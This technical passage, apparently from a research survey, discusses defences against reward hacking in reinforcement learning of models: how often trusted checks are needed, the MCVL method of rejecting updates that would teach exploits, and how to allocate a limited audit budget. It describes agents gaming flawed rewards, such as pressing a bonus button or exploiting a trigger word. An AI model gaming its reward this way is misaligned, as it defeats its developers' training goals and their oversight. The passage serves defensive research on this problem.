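The correction acts on the first two terms but does not protect the last. For example, accepted correct solutions might rise from 50% to 55% of all responses while wrongly flagged ones fall from 10% to 2%. The share of correct responses would then drop from 60% to 57%, even though hacks may have disappeared. If the wrongly flagged solutions all used an unusual method, that method would have nearly vanished, and audits of accepted responses would not reveal the loss.

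Moya and colleagues note that extending their guarantee to this case would require a limit on how fast the rejected correct responses can decline. Their growth condition still holds among the accepted responses. The limits on training records also remain, because false alarms only add possible worlds.

### How often trusted checks were needed

The planted-error experiments of Egashira and colleagues give another estimate of how many trusted checks are needed. Training ran for 500 steps with 256 responses per step. Using a correct checker on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays and required 12,800 trusted checks. Using it on every second step prevented a collapse and required 64,000. A program can do that many checks for arithmetic, but people could not do them for code or medical advice.

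Because the models usually kept using the trigger, the faulty checker eventually accepted every response. Its steps then gave no training signal, and the models learned only from the steps with a trusted check. This explains why rare trusted checks can be enough for a harmless trigger. But a trigger that conflicts with the task spreads during the steps between trusted checks. With a trusted check every second step, the trigger works half the time. Models in another experiment stopped exploiting the word "python" when it worked at that same rate.

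These checks only withheld the reward from wrong answers, while Moya and colleagues' audits also pushed the policy away from hacks. That may be why fewer audits were enough, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

Choosing what to check can matter as much as how often to check. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of policies trained with their own majority answer as the reward. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

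### Testing an update before accepting it

A developer could also test what a reward would teach the policy before training on it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes such a method, MCVL, for agents that learn from individual experiences. When a new experience has a surprising reward, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It then uses the values the agent has learned so far to estimate how well each copy would do. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

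In one of their tasks, an agent earns 1 point for moving a box up and loses 1 for moving it down. Because of a flaw, it also earns 5 points for pressing a button, but pressing the button repeatedly means moving the box down. The copy of the agent that learns from pressing the button pursues it and scores worse by the old values, so the method rejects the experience. In a version where the button doesn't interfere with the box, the method accepts the experience.

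If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, the method is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and accept any that would raise it by more than 2ε. This guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many accepted experiences. The developer also has to know ε, which can be as hard to measure as a detector's error rates.

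The method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward across four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs each, while ordinary agents exploited the flaws. Policies frozen after the initial training did much worse on the robots, so the method still allowed real improvement. But it needed initial data without hacks. In a task where a bucket made every tomato look watered, it also needed a model of the world that the bucket couldn't affect, which is again feedback from a safe state.

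Training two copies of a large language model for each surprising response would take a great deal of compute. A test that needs less might compare a copy trained on a whole suspicious batch with one trained without it, using audited responses to score both copies. Unusual solutions would trigger many of these tests because their rewards are surprising, and an evaluator that had seen only ordinary solutions might reject the unusual ones for the same reason the detector did.

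### Spending a limited audit budget

All of these methods need trusted information, so a developer has to decide where to spend it. Suppose there is time for 300 audits of 10,000 responses that passed the tests, and earlier audits give a rough idea of how common hacks are in each group. The most precise estimate of the total number of hacks comes from making the audits in each group proportional to

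N · √(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p the share of hacks in it. The last column instead reserves 60 audits for flagged solutions that use an unusual method and divides the other 240 by the formula.

| Passing responses | Number | Estimated hacks | Audits by formula | Audits with reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged, common method | 9,300 | 0.5% | 208 | 175 |
| Unflagged, unusual method | 200 | 5% | 14 | 12 |
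| Flagged, common method | 400 | 50% | 63 | 53 |
| Flagged, unusual method | 100 | 30% | 15 | 60 |

The formula assigns only 15 audits to the group where false alarms reduce variety the most. Reserving 60 for that group makes the estimate of total hacks about 7% less precise and lowers the chance of finding at least one missed hack among the unflagged common solutions from 65% to 58%.

In return, auditors can correct false flags. In this example, the detector flags 27% of legitimate unusual solutions and 2% of common ones. If the auditors finish before the update and restore the reward of every solution they clear, the reserve lowers the shares that stay penalized to about 11% and 2%. The extra penalty on the unusual method then falls from 0.25λ to 0.09λ, whereas the formula's split would lower it only to 0.21λ.

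Within each group, the developer should randomly choose which responses to audit and record the probability of each choice. Moya and colleagues show that weighting each audited hack by the inverse of this probability gives an unbiased estimate, as long as every accepted response has some chance of an audit. Under the reserve plan, each hack found among the unflagged common solutions counts as about 53 hacks. Very low probabilities produce very large weights.

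Audit probabilities don't have to be equal. A wrong verdict does more damage on a group's only success than on one of many, because GRPO gives a lone success a larger advantage. Lone successes also tend to come from hard problems, where hacking raises expected reward the most and an unusual solution is most valuable. They should have a higher audit rate whether or not the detector flags them.

When an audit finds a repeated error, repairing its source reduces the number of audits needed later. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study of leaky tests, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Similarly, if the reserved audits keep showing that solutions which search over values are legitimate, the developer can add those solutions to the detector's training data and move the reserved audits to another method.
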